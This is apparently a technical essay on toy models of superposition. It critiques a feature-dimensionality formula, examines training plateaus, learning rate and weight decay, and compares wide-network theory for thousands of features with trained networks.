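Separating two arrows that already overlap can take much longer. Suppose both have length 1 and their dot product is a small positive number c. Each feature leaks into the other's output whenever it is present, which adds about 2pc²/3 to the loss. If the dot product is −c, the ReLU removes the leak unless both features are present, and the added loss is about 2p²c²/3. Training therefore removes a negative overlap 20 times more slowly than a positive one at S = 0.95, and 100 times more slowly at S = 0.99. So we expect a half-trained sparse network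 to have many negative overlaps, as a network with real superposition also does.

The slowdown in Bal's runs was milder than this. Each feature appears about as often in 8,000 steps at S = 0.99 as in 1,600 steps at S = 0.95. Yet about 8% of features still looked superposed after 1,500 steps at S = 0.95, while none did after 8,000 steps at S = 0.99. This may be because Bal's pipeline uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weak gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step.

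### Too many dedicated features

Bal's results for 40, 80 and 160 features have a different problem, which more training wouldn't fix. His printed formula for feature dimensionality is

|W_i|² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)².

Elhage and colleagues scale W_i to length 1 inside the sum, and this formula doesn't. The two versions differ by a factor of the squared length:

D_i = |W_i|² × (the printed value).

The printed and correct formulas for D agree when the arrows have length 1. For an antipodal pair in which each arrow has squared length A, the correct D is always 1/2, but the printed formula gives 1/(2A). For example, the pair W = [1/√2, −1/√2] has A = 1/2, so the printed formula gives D = 1 for both features. That would mean each feature has a dimension to itself, but the two share one.

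Two of Bal's test examples, a set of perpendicular arrows and an ordinary antipodal pair, have arrows of length 1, so D is the same with or without the scaling. His third example has two perpendicular arrows of length 1 and a third arrow, [10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶], that is almost zero. He says that the third feature's D is exactly 1 and that a unit test enforces this. The correct value is 2 × 10⁻¹², so his code probably omits the scaling too.

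The omission matters most for dense features. At S = 0, the best network with equally important features behaves like a linear one, and WᵀW is close to a projection, a matrix that equals its own square. The sum Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² is the i-th diagonal entry of (WᵀW)², which for a projection equals the i-th diagonal entry of WᵀW, |W_i|². The printed formula therefore gives 1 for every feature, whatever directions the network has stored. The correct D_i is |W_i|², which averages 20/40, 20/80 or 20/160.

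Bal's table reports that 100% of features are dedicated at S = 0 for all three sizes. This can't be right, because the D_i can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In a network with 20 dimensions, at most 22 features can have D above 0.9. Two trained networks with 20 dimensions in *The Signs Were Always There* stay within the limit on the sum. The D_i add up to 19.92 in the network with 100 features and 19.88 in the one with 200.

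The next table compares the largest possible share of dedicated features, which we calculated from this limit, with the shares that Bal reports.

| Features | Largest possible share | S = 0 | S = 0.3 | S = 0.6 | S = 0.8 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 100% | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| 80 | 28% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 0% |
| 160 | 14% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |

Seven of the nine non-zero shares could not come from a correct calculation of D, which suggests more strongly than the unit test does that the code has the same fault as the printed formula.

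The table probably still shows a real change, though not the loss of dedicated dimensions. We'd expect a printed value near 1 for every feature while the network works like a linear one, and the values should fall once it starts to rely on the ReLU. It is hard to say how this change depends on the number of features. Bal writes in his caption that networks with more features per dimension need less sparsity before superposition dominates, but in his figures the change comes earliest for 40 features, which suggests the opposite.

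The same fault explains a "third regime" that Bal reports for 160 features at S = 0.99. The printed D is about 0.08 for every feature, which by his thresholds would mean the network had dropped them all. But the squared lengths average about 1.40, so the network does store them. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and says D alone doesn't reveal it.

Multiplying the two numbers gives a correct D of about 0.11, which is above Bal's threshold of 0.1. Dividing 20 dimensions equally among 160 features would give each one 0.125, so the correct D fits a network in which every feature holds nearly an equal share. Squared lengths above 1 aren't unusual. The best pentagon in the sparse limit has a squared length of about 1.37, because longer arrows make up for its negative biases.

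The packing does seem to be real. Bal reports a loss of 0.136 for this cell, much lower than the 0.53 we calculate for a network that stores nothing, or the 0.40 for one that stores 40 of the features as 20 antipodal pairs. It is less clear that the networks had finished training, since nobody knows the best solution for 160 features, whereas we know it for 20.

The convergence finding also holds under the correct formula. When Bal's 20-feature networks are fully trained, their arrows have length 1, so both formulas give the same D. The shares of 8% and 82% could change somewhat, because the arrows in partly trained networks may have other lengths.

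Some of Bal's other results don't use D. In a network with 32 features and 8 dimensions at S = 0.95, where each feature is 0.9 times as important as the one before, the arrows of the 10 least important features shrank almost to zero and the other 22 stayed. Bal also measured the angles between several of the stored arrows directly and found antipodal pairs with cosines of −0.999 or closer to −1.

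### Stopping on a plateau

A network can look fully trained before it is, because the loss can stay almost flat for a long time and then drop. Elhage and colleagues tracked D for each feature in a large network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. For some features, D jumped from one level to another, and some features swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made up of many small jumps like these.

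"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes training a network with six features and three hidden dimensions, where the features formed two groups of three and those in the same group tended to appear together. The network learned in distinct stages, each with its own change in the geometry. It found a linear solution early on and ended with the features at the corners of an octahedron. Other runs took different routes in the middle of training.

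Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, trained a small network to represent six features in two dimensions at S = 0.999, using Adam for 20,000 steps. The main transition came near step 250, just over 1% of the way through training. By then the loss had fallen from 0.0013 to 0.00082, a change they call marginal, while the smallest singular value of the hidden vectors had risen from 0.30 to 2.39. This value measures how much signal the weaker of the two hidden directions carries, and it showed the transition much more clearly than the loss did. This is a single run, so the timing may vary.

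The network probably had more to learn after step 250. In this experiment, each feature is 0.85 times as important as the one before. If the loss is summed over all features, storing nothing gives a loss of 0.00138, which is close to the starting value. Storing only the two most important features gives 0.00077, and storing the four most important as two antipodal pairs gives 0.00032. At step 250, the network's loss was therefore about the same as that of a network storing two features, and more than twice that of one storing the two pairs.

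Stopping training on a plateau like this puts a cell in the wrong region of the diagram. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, for example, some six-feature runs stayed at a 4-gon before becoming a pentagon. Someone who stopped one of these runs at the 4-gon would record four stored features and two ignored ones, but with more training the network would store a fifth.

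Stopping training early should make the shared region of the two-feature diagram look too small. Suppose both weights start close to zero and the biases have their best values. Under plain gradient descent, the extra feature's weight then grows at a rate of 4IV, where V = p/3 − p²/4 as before. At p = 0.01 and I = 0.1, this is about 250 times slower than at p = 1 and I = 1. A step count that suits the dense, equal-importance cells would leave the extra feature unlearned in the sparse, low-importance corner, so the diagram would show it as ignored where the derivation predicts sharing.

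Something similar happens next to the boundary. Once the network has stored the ordinary feature, a very small extra weight of the opposite sign grows at a rate of

2[I(p/3 − p²/4) − p²/3],

provided that the ordinary feature's weight and bias don't change. This rate is zero at the density where ignoring the extra feature becomes stable, which is 0.093 for I = 0.1. At p = 0.09 it is about eight times lower than at p = 0.05, although the feature appears almost twice as often. Giving sparse cells more steps in proportion to 1/p therefore corrects for rare features but not for this slowdown.

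We can't tell from a flat loss curve whether a run has finished, is stuck for good or will jump again later. Longer training can separate the last case from the other two. In the experiments of Neubauer and Assis, runs from the noisy 4-gon had begun to gather at a few loss levels for each sparsity by epoch 3,243. By epoch 20,000 these levels were more distinct, and several of them remained. Most of those runs were probably stuck, since the extra training didn't bring them together at the lowest level. Guo and colleagues also trained their wide networks for longer, up to 50,000 steps, and the results didn't change.

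### Learning rate

The only evidence on learning rate is Neubauer's remark about finding more hexagons with a step size of 0.05 than with 0.005. He and Assis don't say how many runs there were or how many reached a hexagon.

Even if the difference is real, it could be an effect of longer training. With steps ten times as large, 20,000 epochs move the weights about as far as 200,000 epochs at the original rate. The settings also include a momentum of 0.9, so each step keeps 90% of the previous one. When the gradient is steady, this multiplies the distance by another factor of ten at both step sizes. To test whether longer training explains the difference, one could train for 200,000 epochs at 0.005 and see whether hexagons become equally common.

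Moving the weights farther shouldn't by itself rescue a run with a dead feature, because a dead feature has no gradient that would bring it back. If larger steps also produce hexagons from starts where features would otherwise die, they must act early in training, before those features die.

In larger networks, a high learning rate can make some minima unstable because the weights overshoot and move away, but this is unlikely to matter in the smallest toy networks. Plain gradient descent with step size η can settle in a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/η. For a dedicated feature of importance 1, the curvature is 8V, which is at most 8/9, so the minimum becomes unstable only if η exceeds 2.25. For a feature of importance 10, the limit is 0.225. Step sizes of 0.005 and 0.05 are both well below these limits.

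With a higher learning rate or smaller batches, the noise from random batches moves the weights more. This should help more runs get over the low barrier that keeps the extra feature ignored near the boundary, which would bring the observed boundary closer to the derived one. The noise also keeps the final weights from settling exactly, so it makes sense to lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

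The choice of optimiser may matter as much. Under plain gradient descent, a feature with importance 0.1 at first learns ten times more slowly than a feature with importance 1. Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this, so the two weights should grow at similar speeds early on. The less important feature may already have a sizeable weight by the time the more important one is fully stored. If the two weights have opposite signs, this should help the network reach the antipodal pair.

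### Weight decay

Weight decay changes the best solution, but the learning rate and the number of steps do not. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, which under plain gradient descent is the same as adding a penalty λ‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. Training then minimises the reconstruction error plus this penalty, so we need to derive the boundary again from that sum. A network on the wrong side of the old boundary may have reached the best solution for the new loss.

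*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* compares derived and observed diagrams for a network without biases that stores two features in one dimension. The diagrams cover λ from 0 to 0.1 and relative importance of the extra feature from 0 to 5. As λ grows, the region where both features share the dimension shrinks, and the networks increasingly store one feature or none. The region where they store nothing appears at high sparsity and spreads from there.

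We can calculate these boundaries from the post's four candidates. Its code adds the penalty to the sum of the two squared errors, which gives:

| Candidate | Loss including the penalty |
|---|---|
| [0, 0], nothing stored | (1 + I)p/3 |
| [1, 0], extra feature ignored | Ip/3 + λ |
| [0, 1], extra feature dedicated | p/3 + λ |
| [1, −1], both shared | (1 + I)p²/6 + 2λ |

The pair has twice the penalty of a single stored feature. At I = 1, its loss is lower than that of storing one feature only if p(1 − p) > 3λ. With λ = 0.03, this holds for densities between 0.1 and 0.9. From 0.09 to 0.1 the best candidate stores one feature, and below 0.09 it stores nothing. Rarer features always make sharing more attractive when there is no penalty, but with a penalty, sufficiently rare features aren't worth storing, because storing a feature reduces the error by at most p/3 while the penalty stays the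 same however rare the feature is.

The largest value of p(1 − p) is 1/4, so according to these candidates, sharing disappears completely at I = 1 once λ exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. The limit is lower for other importances, and is 0.028 at both I = 0.5 and I = 5. At λ = 0.1, the top of the post's range, the derived diagram should have no sharing.

Incomplete training may explain part of the mismatch between the post's two diagrams, but the candidates are also wrong in a way that matters more as λ grows. Their arrows have a fixed length of 1, while a penalty makes shorter arrows better. If the network stores a single feature, its best squared length is

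1 − 3λ/(2p),

or zero if this is negative. The network therefore starts to store the feature at p = 1.5λ, which is half the density that the fixed candidates give. The arrow also grows continuously from zero there, so the jump in the derived diagram comes from the list of candidates.

With λ = 0.03, I = 1 and p = 0.09, storing nothing and storing one feature at full length both give a loss of 0.060. An antipodal pair whose arrows have a squared length of 1/2 gives 0.047. The derived diagram puts this point on the border between storing nothing and storing one feature, but sharing is better than either. A well-trained network would therefore differ from the diagram here, and the error would be in the diagram.

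The penalty also favours the confused solution, W = [1/√2, 1/√2], which stores the sum of the two features. Its squared weights add up to 1, so its penalty is λ, while the full-length pair has a penalty of 2λ. With λ = 0.03 and I = 1, the confused solution has a lower loss than that pair at densities above about 0.46. Without a penalty, this threshold is 0.571.

In a network with biases, weight decay can also make it harder for a run to leave the state in which it ignores the extra feature. The penalty adds λε² when the extra weight is −ε, so the weight grows from near zero only if

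I(p/3 − p²/4) − p²/3 > λ.

At I = 0.1, the left side is at most about 0.0008. A penalty λ above that keeps a very small extra weight from growing at any density. The full-length pair can still have a lower loss than ignoring the feature for λ up to about 0.0013, so between these two values, runs can get stuck at every density where sharing would be better.

Weight decay doesn't remove the blur in the dense part of the diagram. For two equally important features at p = 1, both the loss and the penalty depend only on the sum of the two squared weights, so every way of dividing that sum between the features remains equally good. Unlike the L1 penalty in the previous section, weight decay doesn't favour arrows that lie along single neurons, because rotating all the arrows together leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

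These formulas assume that the penalty is part of the loss. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights separately, after Adam has rescaled the gradients. Because of the rescaling, weak and strong gradients can lead to steps of similar size, while the shrinkage depends only on the weight. The point where the gradient steps and the shrinkage balance is generally not the minimum of L + λ‖W‖², so the diagram derived from that loss is the wrong prediction for networks trained with AdamW, even with the same λ.

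## Does the match hold with thousands of features?

With two or three features, we can compare candidate arrangements one at a time. With 10,000 features, there are too many candidates to list, but the calculation gets simpler because each output receives small leaks from many features at once, and only their total matters. Guo and colleagues use this to derive a boundary for wide networks, then train networks on both sides of it. The trained networks agree well with the boundary from the full calculation, but less well with the one from the short formula that summarises it.

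The diagram's axes are the width m and the average number of features present in an input, Ē = pn. The network is the usual one with biases, and all features are equally important. Non-zero feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so they average 1 and their squares average 4/3.

### Crosstalk as noise

Suppose the network stores r of its n features, all with arrows of length s and the same bias b, and ignores the rest. The output for a stored feature is then

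ReLU(s²(x_i + η) + b),

where η is the crosstalk from the other stored features in the input. Each of them adds its value multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its arrow and arrow i. With dozens of features present, η is a sum of many small terms, some positive and some negative, so Guo and colleagues treat it as Gaussian noise. They set its mean to zero because the bias can cancel any other mean.

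The variance of η is the number of stored features present, times 4/3, times the average squared cosine between two arrows. Geometry puts a floor under that last factor. Scale all r arrows to length 1 and write their dot products in an r × r table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to r, and at most m of them are non-zero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal r/m. The sum is then r²/m. Taking away the r diagonal entries and dividing by the r(r − 1) others gives

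(r − m) / (m(r − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, and an arrangement that reaches it is a tight frame. For 10,000 features in 350 dimensions, the bound is 0.0028, so a typical cosine is about 0.05 and a typical angle about 87 degrees.

Guo and colleagues assume that trained networks reach the bound. The smallest networks give some reason to doubt this, because three arrows in a plane reach it as a triangle, which for rare features has a higher loss than an antipodal pair plus a dedicated feature. In a wide network, individual overlaps should matter much less, since the distribution of Gaussian noise with mean zero depends only on its variance. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all arrows must have the same length but can point anywhere. The cosines between arrows had the smallest possible variance in every case they measured.

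### How many features to store

An ignored feature has the same loss as before, rescaled to the new range of values:

4p/3 − p².

For a stored feature, one chooses s and b to minimise the average squared error, given the noise. As with the hexagon, a negative bias removes crosstalk but also reduces the feature's own output. One then chooses r, the number of features to store. If the best r is smaller than n, the network should leave some features out even though they are all equally important.

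Guo and colleagues do this numerically for the boundaries in their diagrams. They also derive a formula for the limit in which many features are present, but still far fewer than the network has dimensions. The noise is then small, and the loss of a stored feature is about

(2/3)(p²r/m) log(1/p),

where log is the natural logarithm. This grows with r because every stored feature adds to the crosstalk. An ignored feature has a loss of about 4p/3, however wide the network is.

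It's tempting to put the boundary where these two losses are equal when r = n. But storing one more feature also makes the output of every other stored feature noisier, and this extra harm is as large as the new feature's own loss. The network should therefore store everything only if a stored feature has at most half the loss of an ignored one. That doubles the critical width, to

m* = Ē log(n/Ē).

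The paper's main text gives this expression only up to a constant factor of order 1. The appendix derives the constant as four times the variance of the non-zero values, divided by their mean square. For values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the constant is exactly 1.

### Ten thousand features, fifty at a time

The main example has n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, so each feature appears in one input in 200. The formula gives 50 × log 200, or about 265 dimensions.

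In the trained networks, the arrows at small widths fall into two groups, one with lengths near 1 and one with lengths near 0. The biases split in the same way. As the width increases, more features join the first group, until only one group is left at the critical width. To count the stored features they use

r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴,

which equals k if k arrows have the same length and the others have length zero.

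They don't report a measured critical width for this example, but in one comparison they treat widths from 350 up as storing every feature, which is about a third more than the predicted 265. Most of the gap comes from the formula, which assumes small noise. At 265 dimensions, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which isn't small next to feature values that average 1. We repeated the calculation numerically without that assumption, keeping the number of features present at its average, and found a critical width of about 340.

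| Basis for the width | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Stored and ignored features have equal loss, small-noise formula | 132 |
| Best number of stored features, small-noise formula | 265 |
| Best number of stored features, numerical calculation | about 340 |
| Trained networks treated as storing every feature | 350 and above |

The numerical calculation also shows that storage is poor at the boundary. The best bias is so negative that a feature with a value below about 1.1 produces no output unless crosstalk pushes it up. Storing a feature removes only about half of the loss from ignoring it. So "stores every feature" means that every feature has an arrow of appreciable length, even if the network copies it poorly.

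More extreme sparsity would bring the formula closer to the numerical result, but very slowly. The formula gives a crosstalk variance of about 4/3 divided by log(n/Ē) at the boundary, so n/Ē would have to be around 10⁵⁸ to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1. The formula also predicts that the number of stored features per dimension is constant below the critical width, at about 38 in this example. In the trained networks, this ratio peaks around the transition, at about 29 (10,000 features in 350 dimensions). Guo and colleagues say that no experiment can reach the limit in which the ratio would be constant.

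### How much the comparison can confirm

If the constant in front of Ē log(n/Ē) could be anything of order 1, a comparison can test the shape of the boundary but not its position. Guo and colleagues test the shape by dividing each width by Ē log(n/Ē), and the transitions for different values of Ē line up. This tests the logarithm to some extent, because the formula predicts that the critical width grows by a factor of 3.8 between Ē = 10 and Ē = 50, while proportionality to Ē would give 5.

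To compare positions, Guo and colleagues draw the numerical boundary over the observed diagram. As with the smaller networks, the comparison is by eye. They say they don't locate the critical point precisely and extract only its trend.

The constant from the appendix also gives the wrong trend when the non-zero values of a feature vary less around their average. The formula then gives a smaller critical width, which would shrink to zero if every non-zero value were 1, whereas the trained networks need more dimensions. The numerical calculation gets this trend right. The short formula comes fairly close in the main example, but that doesn't make it reliable for other kinds of data.

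Random variation between runs is a small problem here. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds each, and the spread in the loss and in the fraction of stored features was too small to see in their plots. They ran most other settings with a single seed. The fraction should vary little because it is an average over 10,000 features. Even if an independent coin toss decided whether each feature was stored, the fraction would vary by only about 0.005 between runs. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that each run found the best solution, since all ten could miss it by the same amount.

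The losses are better evidence, and they scale as the calculation predicts on both sides of the critical width. Below it, the trained loss grows roughly in proportion to Ē and falls slowly with m. Above it, the loss grows roughly as Ē² and falls as 1/m.

Guo and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 65,536 features, but all the results in the main text, including the phase diagrams, are for 10,000. Their study of increasing n uses the variant with equal arrow lengths. The results support the calculated loss for stored features in very large networks, but because this variant can't leave any feature out, they can't show whether the boundary stays in the right place.

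### Where the calculation misses

Above the critical width, trained networks have a slightly lower loss than the calculation predicts. Incomplete training would raise the loss, so the calculation must leave out something that lowers it. Guo and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the crosstalk distribution. Its variance can't go below the Welch bound, but it can be lopsided. In the trained networks, large positive crosstalk is rarer than it would be in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. This lowers the loss because only positive crosstalk gets through the ReLU when a feature is absent.

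When Guo and colleagues used the measured cosines instead of the Gaussian, the calculation reproduced the trained loss of the equal-length variant. The lopsidedness shrinks as m/n gets smaller. At the boundary in the main example, m/n is only about 0.035, so the effect on the critical width is probably small.

The predictions are less accurate when features appear with unequal frequencies. Guo and colleagues made feature i appear with a probability proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal. The rarest features are the last to be stored, and the critical width rises with ε while the loss falls. An adapted version of the calculation tracks the rise in critical width. A separate calculation for small differences in frequency correctly predicts that more common features get shorter arrows, less negative biases and a larger share of the dimensions, but it overestimates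 all three effects. At ε = 0.2, the most common feature appears about five times as often as the average one, which is well outside the range where that calculation should hold.

The clear boundary between stored and ignored features disappears when feature frequencies are very unequal. Up to about ε = 1, narrow networks still have two groups of arrows. At ε = 2, the arrow lengths vary continuously from the most common feature to the rarest.

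### A solution that treats every feature alike

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) reached a similar description in *The Persian Rug* by starting from trained networks. They studied equally frequent and equally important features, but let the network learn separate matrices for its two steps. The product of these matrices corresponds to WᵀW. In large networks, its diagonal entries are nearly equal, and so are the biases. In one network with a density of 4.5%, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise.

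If this description is complete, only the diagonal entry, the bias and the variance of the crosstalk matter. The first two can be set freely, and the variance has the same kind of geometric floor as above. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by building a network without training its arrows. They took a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles, and kept m of its n rows. The columns, scaled to length 1, are then n arrows in m dimensions that reach the floor exactly. A picture of their dot products has a regular pattern, like a Persian rug, which trained weights don't have. After tuning the diagonal entry and the bias, they got essentially the same loss as in trained networks over the range of widths they plotted.

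This is good evidence that the detailed arrangement of the arrows hardly matters in a large network. It is weaker evidence that treating all features alike is the best strategy at every width, because the construction doesn't let the network store some features and ignore others. According to the Gaussian calculation for 10,000 features, Ē = 50 and only 100 dimensions, storing about 2,900 features reduces the total loss by roughly 14% compared with storing none. Spreading the dimensions over all 10,000 features reduces it by about 5%. Both reductions are small, so the difference between them would be easy to overlook in a plot of loss against width.

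The two papers don't fully agree. Guo and colleagues put the boundary at m/n = p log(1/p), which depends on the density p but not on the number of features n. At p = 0.01, a network should therefore split its features into two groups whenever m/n is below about 0.05. Cowsik and colleagues instead report that the differences between features fade everywhere in their diagrams as n grows from 128 to 8,192. At 128 features, the diagonal entries varied most where density and relative width were both low, which is where a split should appear. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that this variation comes from uneven crosstalk in small networks.

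Differences in training might explain the disagreement. Cowsik and colleagues stopped a run once the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100. If a network first treats all features alike and only later begins to drop some, this rule could end the run before the split appears. Neither paper tests this guess, but running both training procedures at the same density and relative width could settle it.

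### What has been proved about the arrangements

None of this proves that a tight frame has the lowest loss, or that gradient descent finds one. The mathematical results so far concern a related but simpler question. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) ask when the network's output is non-zero for exactly the features that are present. Their features are either 0 or 1, so the network only has to identify which features are present, not their sizes.

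For features that appear at random, they prove that a nearly tight frame with small overlaps succeeds with high probability if the average number present, Ē, is well below m/log n. Equivalently, the width m must be well above Ē log n, which closely resembles the critical width. Guo and colleagues point out the similarity and interpret it to mean that a network stops storing every feature at about the width where a single threshold can no longer separate present features from absent ones.

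The two widths grow in a similar way, but their sizes differ. With 10,000 features, 50 of them present on average, the theorem requires at least 4,900 dimensions for a 90% chance that every output is correctly zero or non-zero. This is about 14 times the critical width by our calculation, even without the theorem's extra term for the largest overlap. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so fewer dimensions may be enough. Its criterion is also much stricter than a low average loss. A network near the critical width misses many of the weaker features and still has a lower loss than if it ignored some features altogether.

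Ivanitskiy and colleagues also consider networks that must succeed on every possible combination of features. The number of features that can be present is then of the order of √m rather than m/log n. They prove an exact limit for equiangular tight frames, in which the cosines between pairs of arrows differ only in sign. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, the limit is three. Their illustration shows a network of this size correctly identifying six features, which is possible because most combinations are easier than the worst one.

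These theorems show that a given set of arrows works, so they support the kind of arrangement that Guo and colleagues assume, but they don't rule out another with lower squared error.

### Does the start matter less in a wide network?

In small networks, many runs end in the wrong arrangement because of where they started. The close match in wide networks suggests that this problem shrinks with size, and there are some reasons to expect it to.

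With more hidden dimensions, arrows have more room to move. In a plane, an arrow moving to the other side of a neighbour has to pass through the neighbour's direction, where the two features interfere most, or shrink almost to nothing on the way. With a third dimension, it can go around. This may be why Elhage and colleagues found two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than three, though they report the difference without explaining it. A few more dimensions don't solve the problem completely. For a network with ten features, five hidden dimensions and a ReLU on the hidden layer, they still trained 1,000 networks for each density they showed and kept the best.

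Training also has less to change in a wide network. Guo and colleagues start every arrow in a random direction with length 1. The average squared cosine between random arrows is 1/m, which for 10,000 features in 350 dimensions is less than 4% above the smallest possible value, so the directions are nearly good enough before training begins. In another variant, Guo and colleagues kept the random directions fixed and trained only the common length and the common bias. The curve of loss against width kept the same general shape.

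That explains the directions but not which features the network stores. All the arrows start at length 1 and all the biases at zero, so every network begins by storing every feature, and a narrow one has to drop some during training. The dropped features usually end up dead, with negative biases, as in small networks. This directly adds a negligible amount of loss, about 0.4% of an ignored feature's loss in the main example. But a feature dropped too early may be unable to return, so the number of stored features could depend on the order in which training drops features.

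A less favourable start would test this. If half the features of a network above its critical width began with arrows of length zero and negative biases, they would be dead from the first step and should stay dead however wide the network was. Very short arrows with zero biases would be a fairer test, because every feature could still grow. Guo and colleagues tried neither. They used one kind of start and trained for 30,000 steps without weight decay, using one learning-rate schedule that rises to 0.004 over the first 2,000 steps and falls to 0.0002 by step 20,000.

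Failures can also be harder to detect in a larger network, even if they are no less common. In the networks with many features that Elhage and colleagues followed through training, individual features still jumped between arrangements and swapped places. One poorly placed feature greatly changes the loss of a two-feature network, but among 10,000 features it changes the average loss by about one part in 10,000. A wide network could therefore contain many small local mistakes and still match the predicted loss and number of stored features.
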